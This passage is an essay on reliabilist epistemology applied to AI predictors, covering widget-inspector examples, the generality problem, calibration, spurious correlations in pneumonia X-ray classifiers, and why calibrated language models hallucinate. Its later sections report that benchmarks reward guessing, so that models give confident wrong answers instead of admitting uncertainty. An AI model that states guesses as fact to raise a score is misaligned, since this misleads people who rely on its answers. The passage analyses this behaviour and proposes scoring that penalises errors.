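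Goldman acknowledges that the principle for inference can count a conclusion as justified even when the argument for it probably contains a mistake. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of introducing an error. The chance that every step is sound is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, but the conclusion still counts as justified because each step is conditionally reliable. This problem is related to the lottery paradox, and it matters for language models that write out long chains of reasoning. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without considering such cases, and that a theorist could make the principles stricter.

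David Armstrong had already used a thermometer as a model of knowledge in 1973. A good thermometer reads 20 degrees only if the temperature is about 20 degrees, and Armstrong thought a belief is knowledge when it indicates the truth in a similar way. His standard was stricter than Goldman's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required more than a good record, because the belief had to have properties that guarantee its truth by the laws of nature.

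Goldman defines a process as an operation that maps inputs to outputs, which fits predictors well. The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. Goldman rejects a requirement that believers have views about how their beliefs arise, partly because it would rule out justified beliefs in animals and young children. But he also specifies that the outputs are states of believing something. If a predictor has no such states, its outputs can't be justified beliefs, however accurate they are.

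### Smith, Jones and Brown

If a high proportion of true beliefs were enough for justification, someone who always guesses the same answer would be justified whenever that answer is usually right. Adler (2005) makes this objection in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, using the example of a factory where exactly one in every thousand widgets is defective. One inspector plays video games and stamps every widget "OK" without using his detector, so he is right about 999 widgets in each batch of 1,000.

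His colleague Jones carefully tests every widget. She and the detector have an error rate of 0.003, caused by noise that nobody has managed to trace, so on average she is right 997 times in 1,000. When the manager threatens Smith's job, he protests that his method is faster and more accurate than hers. He offers to bet, at even odds, that he is right whenever they disagree. He would win about three times out of four, because in an average batch Jones rejects the defective widget and about three good ones.

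Adler thinks that Jones can be justified in believing outright that a widget is OK, but Smith can only be justified in being 99.9% confident that it is. If Smith said that a particular widget was OK, his manager could correct him by saying that he means he is almost sure. Smith's belief isn't sensitive, since he would have stamped the widget even if it had been defective. Adler also distinguishes a fixed rate of error from fallibility. Smith's method guarantees one mistake per batch, whereas Jones could get every widget right, and any mistakes she makes come from interference with a method that otherwise works.

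He then introduces Brown, who tests each widget as Jones does but also takes account of how rare defects are. When the detector reads "OK", Brown calculates the probability that the widget really is OK:

$$\frac{0.997 \times 0.999}{0.997 \times 0.999 + 0.003 \times 0.001} = 0.999997$$

Adler says Brown's case doesn't solve the problem, though a reliabilist might hope that it shows how examining the widgets improves reliability. Brown's result is more accurate than Smith's 0.999, but it doesn't explain what entitles anyone to move from a high probability to an outright belief. Brown must still either treat his examination as good enough for outright belief, as Jones does, or keep a small probability of error in mind, as Smith should.

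But Brown's calculation gives the reliabilist a better reply than Adler allows, because it also applies to Jones. Her overall accuracy of 0.997 combines two kinds of verdict. When she passes a widget, she is right 99.9997% of the time, so if the relevant process is passing widgets that the detector has passed, she is more reliable than Smith. Changing the numbers wouldn't help Adler much, since any detector that passes good widgets more often than defective ones gives the same advantage. Her rejections are much worse:

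$$\frac{0.997 \times 0.001}{0.997 \times 0.001 + 0.003 \times 0.999} \approx 0.25$$

A reliabilist can say that Jones is justified in believing that the widgets she passes are OK, but not in believing that the ones she rejects are defective. Adler doubts that her error rate belongs in such calculations, because he attributes the errors to outside interference, but about three in four of the widgets she rejects are OK, whatever causes the errors.

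This explains why Jones is better off than Smith, but not why Smith should be unjustified, since a rate of 99.9% would meet almost any threshold. Some reliabilists may accept that Smith is justified, as most participants in the lottery surveys would probably say. Others might point out that Smith understands the widgets less well than Jones, and that poor understanding leads to more false beliefs in the long run. Adler replies that whether poor understanding leads to more false beliefs depends on circumstances, and that it is a defect in itself.

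Adler's appeal to guaranteed error is less convincing, since it depends on each batch having exactly one defect. If defects occurred at random with the same average frequency, about 37% of batches would have none, and Smith would get every widget in them right. If Jones's errors were also random, she would manage this in only about 5% of batches. Yet Smith would be no more entitled to his beliefs than before. The problem seems to be that his stamp doesn't depend on the widget. He resembles a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room that is nearly always at 20 degrees. Adler exempts theories like Armstrong's from his criticism because they don't define reliability as a high proportion of truths.

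### Reliable processes that nobody has checked

Another objection is that a belief may be unjustified even if the process behind it responds to the facts, because the believer has no reason to trust that process. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, discusses Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right. Norman has no evidence for or against his power. He has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and believes it. According to simple reliabilism, this belief is justified. BonJour finds it irrational because, from his own point of view, Norman had no way of knowing where the president was.

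In Keith Lehrer's version, which is closer to a machine, a surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer in the head of a man called Truetemp, along with a computer that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp then believes that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, without knowing why. An accurate but untested predictor is in a similar position, and so is a person who believes its answers without any reason to trust them.

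Reliabilists have tried to explain these judgements without giving up the theory. One suggestion is that people keep mental lists of good and bad processes and judge beliefs accordingly. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the bad list, so Norman's belief seems unjustified even when we stipulate that his power is reliable. A related reply measures reliability in the actual world instead of Norman's. Beddor points out that this works less well for Truetemp, because nobody has ever had such an implant and we have no record to judge it by. New kinds of predictor also lack a record.

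Jack Lyons adds that a belief that doesn't come from inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, and whose workings aren't open to introspection. This excludes Truetemp's implant, and Lyons thinks it also excludes Norman's power if he acquired it suddenly. A trained network could arguably qualify, since it learns within the limits of a design fixed in advance. Beddor questions whether origins should matter so much. He imagines a member of a naturally clairvoyant species who was born without the ability but gained an even more reliable form of it from radioactive waste an hour after birth.

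Goldman qualifies his view for cases where a person has evidence that a process is unreliable. He describes a man whose parents falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. The man has excellent reason to believe them but continues to trust his memories, which are accurate. Goldman concludes that the beliefs based on those memories aren't justified, because the man could and should have used another reliable process, taking account of what his parents said, and this would have led him to give the beliefs up.

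Under this condition, a predictor that can take in a warning may lose its justification where a simpler one would keep it. Suppose a language model's input includes a reliable notice that its training data on a certain drug were corrupt. If the model can use the notice but answers as before, it loses its justification. A tumour classifier has no way to take in such a warning about its own data, so its outputs remain justified. This may be less odd than it sounds, because BonJour's charge that Norman is irresponsible assumes that Norman could have asked himself where his belief came from. The charge has little force against a simple classifier, but it has more against a hospital that uses the classifier without testing it, since the staff can ask where its outputs come from.

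### Which process?

To measure reliability, one must first decide which process to measure. Suppose a language model gets 99% of famous people's birthdays right but only 5% of obscure people's. If 90% of the birthday questions it receives are about famous people, its overall accuracy on birthdays is about 90%. Now suppose it gives the correct date for an obscure person. That answer came from a fairly reliable process if the process is answering birthday questions, but from a very unreliable one if the process is answering questions about obscure people's birthdays. If the process is answering this exact prompt, and the model always gives the same answer, its accuracy is 100%.

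Reliabilism faces the generality problem, which Goldman noticed and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman later developed into an objection. In their example, a man sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon. The process that produced his belief can be described broadly as vision or narrowly as seeing a maple tree in sunlight, and the success rate may differ depending on the description. Unless reliabilists can say which description counts, they haven't said whether he is justified.

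Psychology may identify the steps that produce the belief, and statistics may identify the conditions that affect accuracy. James Beebe proposes starting with the information-processing procedure and dividing its uses until further division makes no statistical difference to accuracy. For a language model, an obvious division would be by the number of relevant training documents, which strongly affected accuracy in the nanochat experiments. But Dutant and Olsson proved that Beebe's method either gives no definite answer or divides so finely that every true belief counts as reliably formed. In the second case, a lucky guess at an obscure birthday would be justified.

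Ordinary language offers a rougher solution. In experiments by Martin Jönsson, people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions tended to choose the same verbs to describe how the characters had reached them. Their estimates of reliability also tended to match their judgements about justification. People would probably say that the man with the maple tree "saw" it. It's less clear what they would say about a language model. "It looked it up" may describe an answer copied from a document in the input, but there is no established verb for producing a date from parameters. Whatever phrase people used might cover both Einstein's birthday and a fabricated one.

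In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman uses AI systems to argue against counting every possible use of a process. A system may be reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs. A radiologist seems justified in trusting a program that reads chest scans even if it would fail on holiday photographs. Buijsman prefers a local range of similar cases. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that this range must be wide enough that the connection between input and output isn't accidental. This approach is easier to apply to predictors than to people, because researchers can run thousands of similar cases and count the errors, but they still have to decide which cases are similar. For example, birthdays of obscure people seem a more reasonable group than birthdays in general, because obscurity affects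 how the model performs.

Juan Comesaña argues that the generality problem isn't special to reliabilism, since any account of doxastic justification must say what a belief is based on, which also requires choosing a description. If he is right, the problem is no reason to prefer another theory, although hospital staff still need to know which accuracy figure applies to a given patient.

### When conditions change

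Even a specified process can be reliable in some surroundings and unreliable in others. Beddor imagines Renée, whose experiences are just like ours but are caused by a demon. When she seems to pick up a coffee cup, there is no cup. Her perceptual processes are unreliable, so simple reliabilism implies that her beliefs are unjustified. Yet she seems to respond to her experiences exactly as she should. Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem.

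Something similar happens to a predictor when the data change after training. Grote and colleagues mention that as COVID-19 mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. A program trained on those symptoms could process the same inputs in the same way as before and be wrong much more often. If its earlier diagnoses were justified, are the new ones?

One reply is that Renée's beliefs are unjustified but blameless, much as a driver whose speedometer has just broken may slightly exceed the speed limit without being to blame. This fits the COVID program rather well, since its diagnoses seem to have lost their justification through no fault in its calculations. Beddor finds the reply less satisfying for Renée, because there seems to be nothing else she ought to believe.

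Other reliabilists judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions. On one version, normal conditions are those in which the process can fulfil its function. Perception's function is to track the environment, which it can't do in the demon's world, so the conditions there aren't normal. Renée's beliefs can therefore be justified. But a diagnostic program also has a function, which its designers gave it. If the same reasoning applies, its diagnoses remain justified after the virus changes, even if most of them are false. That seems wrong once the change has lasted for months. Perhaps the difference is that Renée has no way to discover her situation, whereas a hospital can compare the program's diagnoses with laboratory results. In that case, her justification depends partly on her lack of contrary evidence, which a pure theory of reliability leaves out.

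A gradual change in reliability also makes it unclear which period to measure it over. Weather forecasts have improved, for example, so forming a belief from one is more reliable now than 20 years ago. Matthew Frise points out that reliabilists seldom say whether they mean reliability at the time of the belief, over the whole past, or over some shorter period.

Conversely, a bad process can succeed because something makes its outputs come true. Goldman considered a benevolent demon who makes wishful thinking come true, and suggested that reliability might count only in surroundings that nobody has manipulated. He also imagined a person whose beliefs about the next split second come true because he believes them, and denied that this would make the beliefs justified. Similarly, if enough traders act on a financial model's forecasts, some of the forecasts may come true for that reason alone.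 The model's high accuracy would then show that people trusted it, not that it had detected a pattern that existed independently of its forecasts.

### Reliability for credences

A predictor that outputs probabilities needs a different measure, because a forecast of 0.6 isn't simply true or false. One option is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false. We could then measure a process's reliability by its average score.

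The philosophers Dunn and Tang object that this is unfair to moderate credences. A process that assigns 0.6 to claims that are true 60% of the time has an average score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 anyone can get by assigning 0.5 to everything. But a credence of 0.6 may be exactly right for someone who sees a vague silhouette that looks like a horse, because the evidence is poor.

Calibration avoids this problem. On the calibration account, a credence is justified if it comes from a well-calibrated process, and a process that gives moderate credences can be perfectly calibrated. Goldman objected in 1986 that if 70% of someone's opinions happen to be true, she could become perfectly calibrated by giving them all a credence of 0.7, even if she had no good reason for that figure. Dunn replies that she is reliable only if she would remain calibrated in similar circumstances, and that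 she wouldn't if it is just chance that 70% of her opinions are true.

The forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day survives this reply. The town has a stable climate, so she would be calibrated in most similar circumstances too. But her forecast is the same on wet days and dry days. Someone who already knows that it rains on 30% of days can learn nothing from it about any particular day:

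$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{she says 30\%}) = P(\text{rain}) = 0.3$$

Unlike the forecaster who says 30% every day, a second forecaster says 60% on 40 out of 100 days and 10% on the other 60. It rains on 24 of the first group of days and six of the second. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and expect 30 days of rain, but only the second helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The difference does show up in their average Brier scores, which are 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.15 for the second. For the breast samples, the equivalent of the first forecaster would be a classifier that gave every lump a 34% chance of being malignant.

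Tang therefore requires a justified credence to have a suitable ground and to approximately match the objective probability that the claim is true, given that ground. A forecaster who knows only the town's climate meets this condition with a credence of 0.3. If she has also seen black clouds gathering, the climate is still a ground that supports 0.3, so Tang needs to explain why she can't rely on it alone. Pettigrew argues that calibration, when adjusted for the believer's evidence, gives the same verdicts as a version of Tang's account. Both approaches combine reliabilism with evidentialism, because a good match between probabilities and frequencies isn't enough by itself.

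### What a held-out test establishes

Unlike Norman, a predictor usually has a test record, based on cases that its developers kept out of training. Suppose there are $n$ independent test cases, the measured accuracy is $\hat a$, and the true accuracy is $a$. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P(|\hat a - a| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

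With 10,000 cases, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of about 0.014, so the measured accuracy has at least a 95% chance of being within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. This holds even if no one understands how the system works. With only 227 cases, as in the breast-sample study, the margin is about nine points. Methods that take into account that the accuracy is near 95% reduce the margin to about three points.

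The 95% describes the testing procedure. Grote and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds before anyone draws the sample, and that an unrepresentative sample can still give a misleading result. They also stress that developers must not use the test cases to choose the model. If developers keep adjusting the model until its score improves, they are fitting it to those cases, and the score will tend to overstate its accuracy.

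The result also concerns an average, so a test can measure the constant guesser's accuracy very precisely without showing that it misses everyone who is ill. Reporting accuracy separately for sick and healthy people would reveal this. But if the disease affects one person in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 would include only about ten sick people, too few to estimate precisely how well a better system detects the disease.

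All these calculations assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Together with independence, this is called the independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) assumption. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, argue that guarantees based on it can be circular. They consider a system whose target is the true probability of an event, such as rain tomorrow. To count its errors, we would have to know when its forecast differed from the true probability, but we can observe only whether it rained. The i.i.d. assumption addresses this by treating the cases as sharing a single true probability. Kim and Kang prove that the guarantee then relies on a claim about the true probability, which is what the system was supposed to learn.

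Their proof doesn't apply directly to the tumour classifier's accuracy, because a pathologist can find out whether a lump was malignant, and so whether the classifier was right, without knowing any true probability. But Kim and Kang also make the broader point that no finite record can establish that later cases will follow the same distribution. This does apply to the classifier, because 10,000 correct diagnoses this year don't prove that next year's patients will be similar.

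A reliabilist can answer that justification requires the assumption to be true, but doesn't require anyone to have proved it. All learning from experience depends on some similarity between past and future, so requiring proof would also rule out most ordinary beliefs. Kim and Kang's alternative shows how demanding such a standard is, because it requires the system to derive its success from the record without any general assumption about the data. They show that this is possible for the probability of a sentence within a finite collection of everything people have said or written so far, but their result doesn't cover sentences nobody has used yet.

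Testing a predictor's reliability can be circular, though. Jonathan Vogel imagines Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without any evidence that it works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right. After many such "successes", she concludes that the gauge is reliable. This method could never have shown that the gauge was wrong. A developer who used a model's own answers to mark its test would make the same mistake. A model can fail a test marked against independently checked diagnoses, and repeating that test on recent patients can reveal that the distribution has changed.

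### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek proposed computational reliabilism to explain when researchers can trust results that they can't check directly. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applies the theory to computer simulations and holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results when the simulation is a reliable process that mostly gives trustworthy results. The theory is about the user's belief, so it doesn't require the computer to believe anything. A later restatement, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), describes reliability as giving the user reasons that further information can defeat.

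In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. He argues that users need not trace how an algorithm reached its output, and proposes three types of "reliability indicator" instead. The first type concerns technical performance, such as validation against clinical data and the history of similar methods. The second concerns scientific practice, including whether experts have built sound concepts into the system. The third is social, such as debate and attempts to replicate results. Indicators can also count against a system. Durán cites Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses after its makers failed to test its software properly. He also discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which he says succeeded in the United States but often disagreed with local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. It may have been reliable in only some places.

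Durán's main example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal. They used more than 1,850 photographs, including about 1,120 of people without convictions, and Durán reports that the program classified about 95% correctly. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán nevertheless thinks that the program's classification doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the program has no connection with established knowledge about them.

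The conclusion is surely right, but it's harder to reach from Durán's own definition of a reliable algorithm as one that mostly produces true outputs. If the indicators are only evidence of accuracy, a measured accuracy of 95% should count for a great deal. If the indicators can outweigh even genuine accuracy, then justification requires something besides reliability. Durán does say that reliability is a tendency and not just a track record, and he doubts the program would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces.

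A simpler objection to the program appeals only to reliability. About two in five of the photographs showed people the researchers had labelled as criminals. Suppose instead that the program is used on a population in which one person in 100 is a criminal, and that it misclassifies 5% of each group. Out of 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 criminals and wrongly flag 495 others, so only about 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals. Even if the original figure was accurate, it wouldn't justify believing that a flagged person is a criminal.

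Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions how the indicators transmit justification to an algorithm's results, and whether anyone can assess an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features. Durán says he won't explain how indicators confer reliability and has no complete answer to how conflicting indicators should be weighed. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) shares his view that users don't need transparency, but puts more emphasis on explaining why particular features make a system reliable. Grote and colleagues add that expert judgement and established standards are useful guides only where a field already functions well. Machine learning can disrupt those standards, as when judges disagree about how much to rely on a risk score, so the theory may assume the guidance it is meant to provide.

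Paul Humphreys objects to relying on frequency, arguing that a few extreme errors can be reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, however rare they are. In response, Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* proposes conditions meant to prevent such errors. Another possible response is that the harm an error causes affects whether people should use a system, but not whether its ordinary outputs are justified. That seems right for errors that are merely harmful, but a bizarre error may reveal that the system has been relying on something other than what its users supposed. Grote and colleagues describe medical programs that learned to classify diseases using annotations in the margins of images. Such a program could score very well at the hospital where it was trained while making little use of the parts of the image that show the patient's body.

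## When does a correlation connect a predictor to the facts?

A medical program that relies on annotations in the margin of an image invites the complaint that it has only learned correlations. Many people say the same of predictors in general. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI systems without causal grounding "sophisticated correlation machines". He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between the probability of $Y$ when we observe $X$ and the probability of $Y$ when we set $X$ ourselves:

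$$P(Y \mid X = x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \mid \text{do}(X = x))$$

When a barometer reads low, a storm is more likely, but pushing the needle down doesn't make one more likely. In general, a system trained only on observations needs extra assumptions to predict what an intervention would do.

This objection would also rule out justified beliefs that people form by reading instruments. A thermometer also works by correlation, and someone who reads a barometer can be justified in expecting a storm without thinking that barometers cause storms. Whether a patient has pneumonia and when Einstein was born are questions about how things are, not about what would happen if someone intervened. A correlation can be enough to answer them, but it matters why the correlation exists.

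### Where correlations come from

Sometimes the fact causes the cue. Warmth makes the mercury in a thermometer expand, and an infection makes part of a lung look white on an X-ray. If the fact had been different, the cue would probably have been different too.

Sometimes a common cause connects a predictor to the facts. Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also helps cause a storm. The reading is informative as long as pressure moves the needle, but useless if the needle is stuck.

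A correlation can also be an accident of the data. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a Covid classifier whose developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Images in the two collections showed different amounts of space above the patient's shoulders, and the classifier used this difference. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* describes a cruder case, in which many published studies took their non-Covid images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A program that compared these with X-rays of adult Covid patients could score well by telling children from adults.

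*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) points out that observational data alone generally isn't enough to tell which correlations are spurious and which reflect a stable mechanism. Testing the Covid classifier on held-out images wouldn't help if those images came from the same two collections, because they would contain the same accidental correlation.

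### The hospital markings

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied such a case. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained a neural network on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images to detect pneumonia, then tested it on new patients.

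They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

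The model did better on the mixture than on either of its parts, which suggests that it was not responding only to lungs. In the mixture, most of the patients with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and most of those without it come from the NIH, so recognising the hospital helps a great deal in predicting pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

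A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

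The researchers then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. Each of five training sets included 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. Still, this is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue, since little else differed between the training sets.

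The link between the token and pneumonia was partly due to a common cause. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so being a patient there explains both the token and the higher risk. The link was also partly an accident of labelling, because Mount Sinai cases were labelled positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

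In either case, the token works like the proportion of gatecrashers at the concert, because it is the same for every patient at the hospital, sick or healthy. It is still useful, since a doctor's credence should take account of how common pneumonia is among the hospital's patients. But if the doctor assumes that the model's score is based on the patient's lungs and then adjusts it for the local rate of pneumonia, she will count the same evidence twice.

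Even if a predictor used only signs that the disease causes, its probabilities would have to vary with how common the disease is. Suppose a white patch appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without it. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with the patch has about a 90% chance of having pneumonia. At the NIH's rate of 1.2%, the chance is only about 18%. Fokoué argues that a predictor using only causal features would do equally well in every environment, but his proof concerns features that help to produce the outcome, and most features useful in diagnosis are effects of the disease.

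An effect of a disease is a good sign of it only if the effect is already present when someone consults the predictor. Zech and colleagues mention that doctors treat pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, with a chest tube, so a program may learn to detect the tube. The collapsed lung led to the tube through a doctor's diagnosis. But a new patient in an emergency department has no tube yet, so the program could miss the people who most need it.

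### The Justification Deficit

*Beyond Accuracy*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measures this problem as a "Justification Deficit", the degree to which a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. For the pneumonia model, the natural test would be to erase the metal token from each image and count how many confident diagnoses changed. The paper's experiments used two benchmarks whose causal structure was known. High accuracy didn't guarantee a low deficit, and standard training routinely improved predictions while increasing the deficit.

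The measure captures something that accuracy misses, but a low deficit can't be enough for justification. The constant guesser's answer doesn't depend on any feature, so by this definition it would have no deficit. The measure also requires someone to know which features are irrelevant. That is possible in a benchmark built for the purpose, but at Mount Sinai the researchers noticed some of the cues only after looking through the images by hand. One cue was that the emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed.

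### From facts to text to model

A causal chain can connect a language model's answers to the facts even though the model has no instruments for observing the world. Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. Someone recorded the date, biographers and encyclopaedia writers copied it, and thousands of web pages repeated it. Training on those pages adjusted the model's parameters so that it gives "14 March" when asked for his birthday. If Einstein had been born a week later, the records would show the later date, and the model would very probably give that date instead. In this case the fact causes the cue, though through many people's writing.

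The chain from the facts to the model can break when people write things down. If writers share a misconception, the model may learn it, and agreement among many pages gives little protection if they all copied the same source. Kalai and colleagues list such inherited mistakes among the causes of language model errors.

The connection can also break between the text and the answer. Fokoué reports an experiment on hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. When a family name was statistically associated with an attribute in the training text, the model confidently gave that attribute to people with the name, even when it was false of them. Like the metal token, the surname carries information about a group but not about how a particular member differs from the rest.

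### What is written and what is true

Even if an unbroken chain connects a model to the facts, initial training teaches it how likely a sentence is to be written, not how likely it is to be true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because of the reviews. People often write sentences like this, so it is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model makes up such a sentence, with a name, a restaurant and a day, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

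Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor to separate the two probabilities. Their main aim is to build a system without goals of its own, but the method is directly relevant to belief. Before training, a program would rewrite the data so that most ordinary text becomes a record that someone claimed $x$, with the source and date. Only measurements, completed computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts. Users could still ask the predictor about $x$ itself, which it would treat as a hypothesis and whose truth it would infer from the record of who claimed what.

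Bayes' theorem shows why this would make a difference:

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{claims})}{P(\text{not } x \mid \text{claims})} = \frac{P(x)}{P(\text{not } x)} \times \frac{P(\text{claims} \mid x)}{P(\text{claims} \mid \text{not } x)}$$

If people would repeat a good story about as often whether or not it was true, thousands of repetitions barely change the probability that it happened. A model that only continues text would still give the story a high probability, because people write it so often.

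Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that the ideal answer can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the starting probabilities are bad. Their predictor would still need a way to work out which sources to believe, and people have trouble with that too.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala proved that good text prediction itself leads to falsehoods about arbitrary facts. These are facts that no rule would let anyone work out, such as what a stranger had for lunch. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors.

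Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements about people's lunches, and 500 of them occur only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing takes the share of statements seen exactly once, here one half, as the probability that the next such statement will be new. A calibrated model matches the frequencies of natural text, so it must give about half of its probability to new statements. But nothing in the data separates the true new statements from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so about half of the model's statements about lunch will be false. A model that only recited its training text would avoid these errors, but it wouldn't be calibrated, because it would give new statements no probability.

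*Innovation* (2026) restates the result in terms of the "missing mass", the share of naturally occurring facts absent from the training data. If the model is calibrated, its hallucination rate roughly equals the missing mass. One version of the bound is uninformative once the training data are large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements, but a further assumption about the probabilities removes this limitation.

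Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that give a birthday found nowhere else in the data, and let $\delta$ measure miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

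With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the correction terms take only about one percentage point off $s$.

The number of birthdays the model has seen once matters because it indicates how many it has never seen, and those are the ones it has to make up. The model could still remember every birthday it has seen once.

The same model can therefore be connected to some facts and guess at others. Its answer about Einstein's birthday depends on thousands of documents that give the date because he was born on it. Its answer about an obscure person may depend on a single obituary, or on nothing to do with that person. Suppose the model has retained the birthdays of 50 out of 1,000 obscure people and picks a random date for the other 950. It will get about two or three of those right by luck. Nearly all of its correct answers are connected to the facts, but its answers look the same whether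 it remembered the date, guessed wrong or guessed right.

Giving each unknown date a probability of 1/365 would be no mistake. The errors come from stating one of the dates outright.

### Why guessing survives

Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make up facts that its training text repeats, or facts that follow rules, such as sums. No model has to make up other facts, either. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Its output wouldn't match the frequencies of natural text, but it would never hallucinate. Developers can move a language model toward this behavior after its initial training.

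They have often had a reason not to. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit at all for admitting uncertainty. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

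$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and guessing a birthday at random would be a very bad bet.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that does penalise wrong answers. It asks difficult factual questions and subtracts the percentage answered incorrectly from the percentage answered correctly, so declining to answer does not lower the score. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By December 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67, although the company had since removed questions that had become too easy.

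Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. So when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so only about 4% of the time, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*).

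We can estimate from these figures that a person who trusted every full answer would be misled about 13% of the time by Claude Fable 5.2 and at most about 5% of the time by Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 has the higher score but is riskier to trust on these questions, because it attempts more of those it can't answer. But a low rate of wrong answers doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

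### Is generative AI reliable but unsafe?

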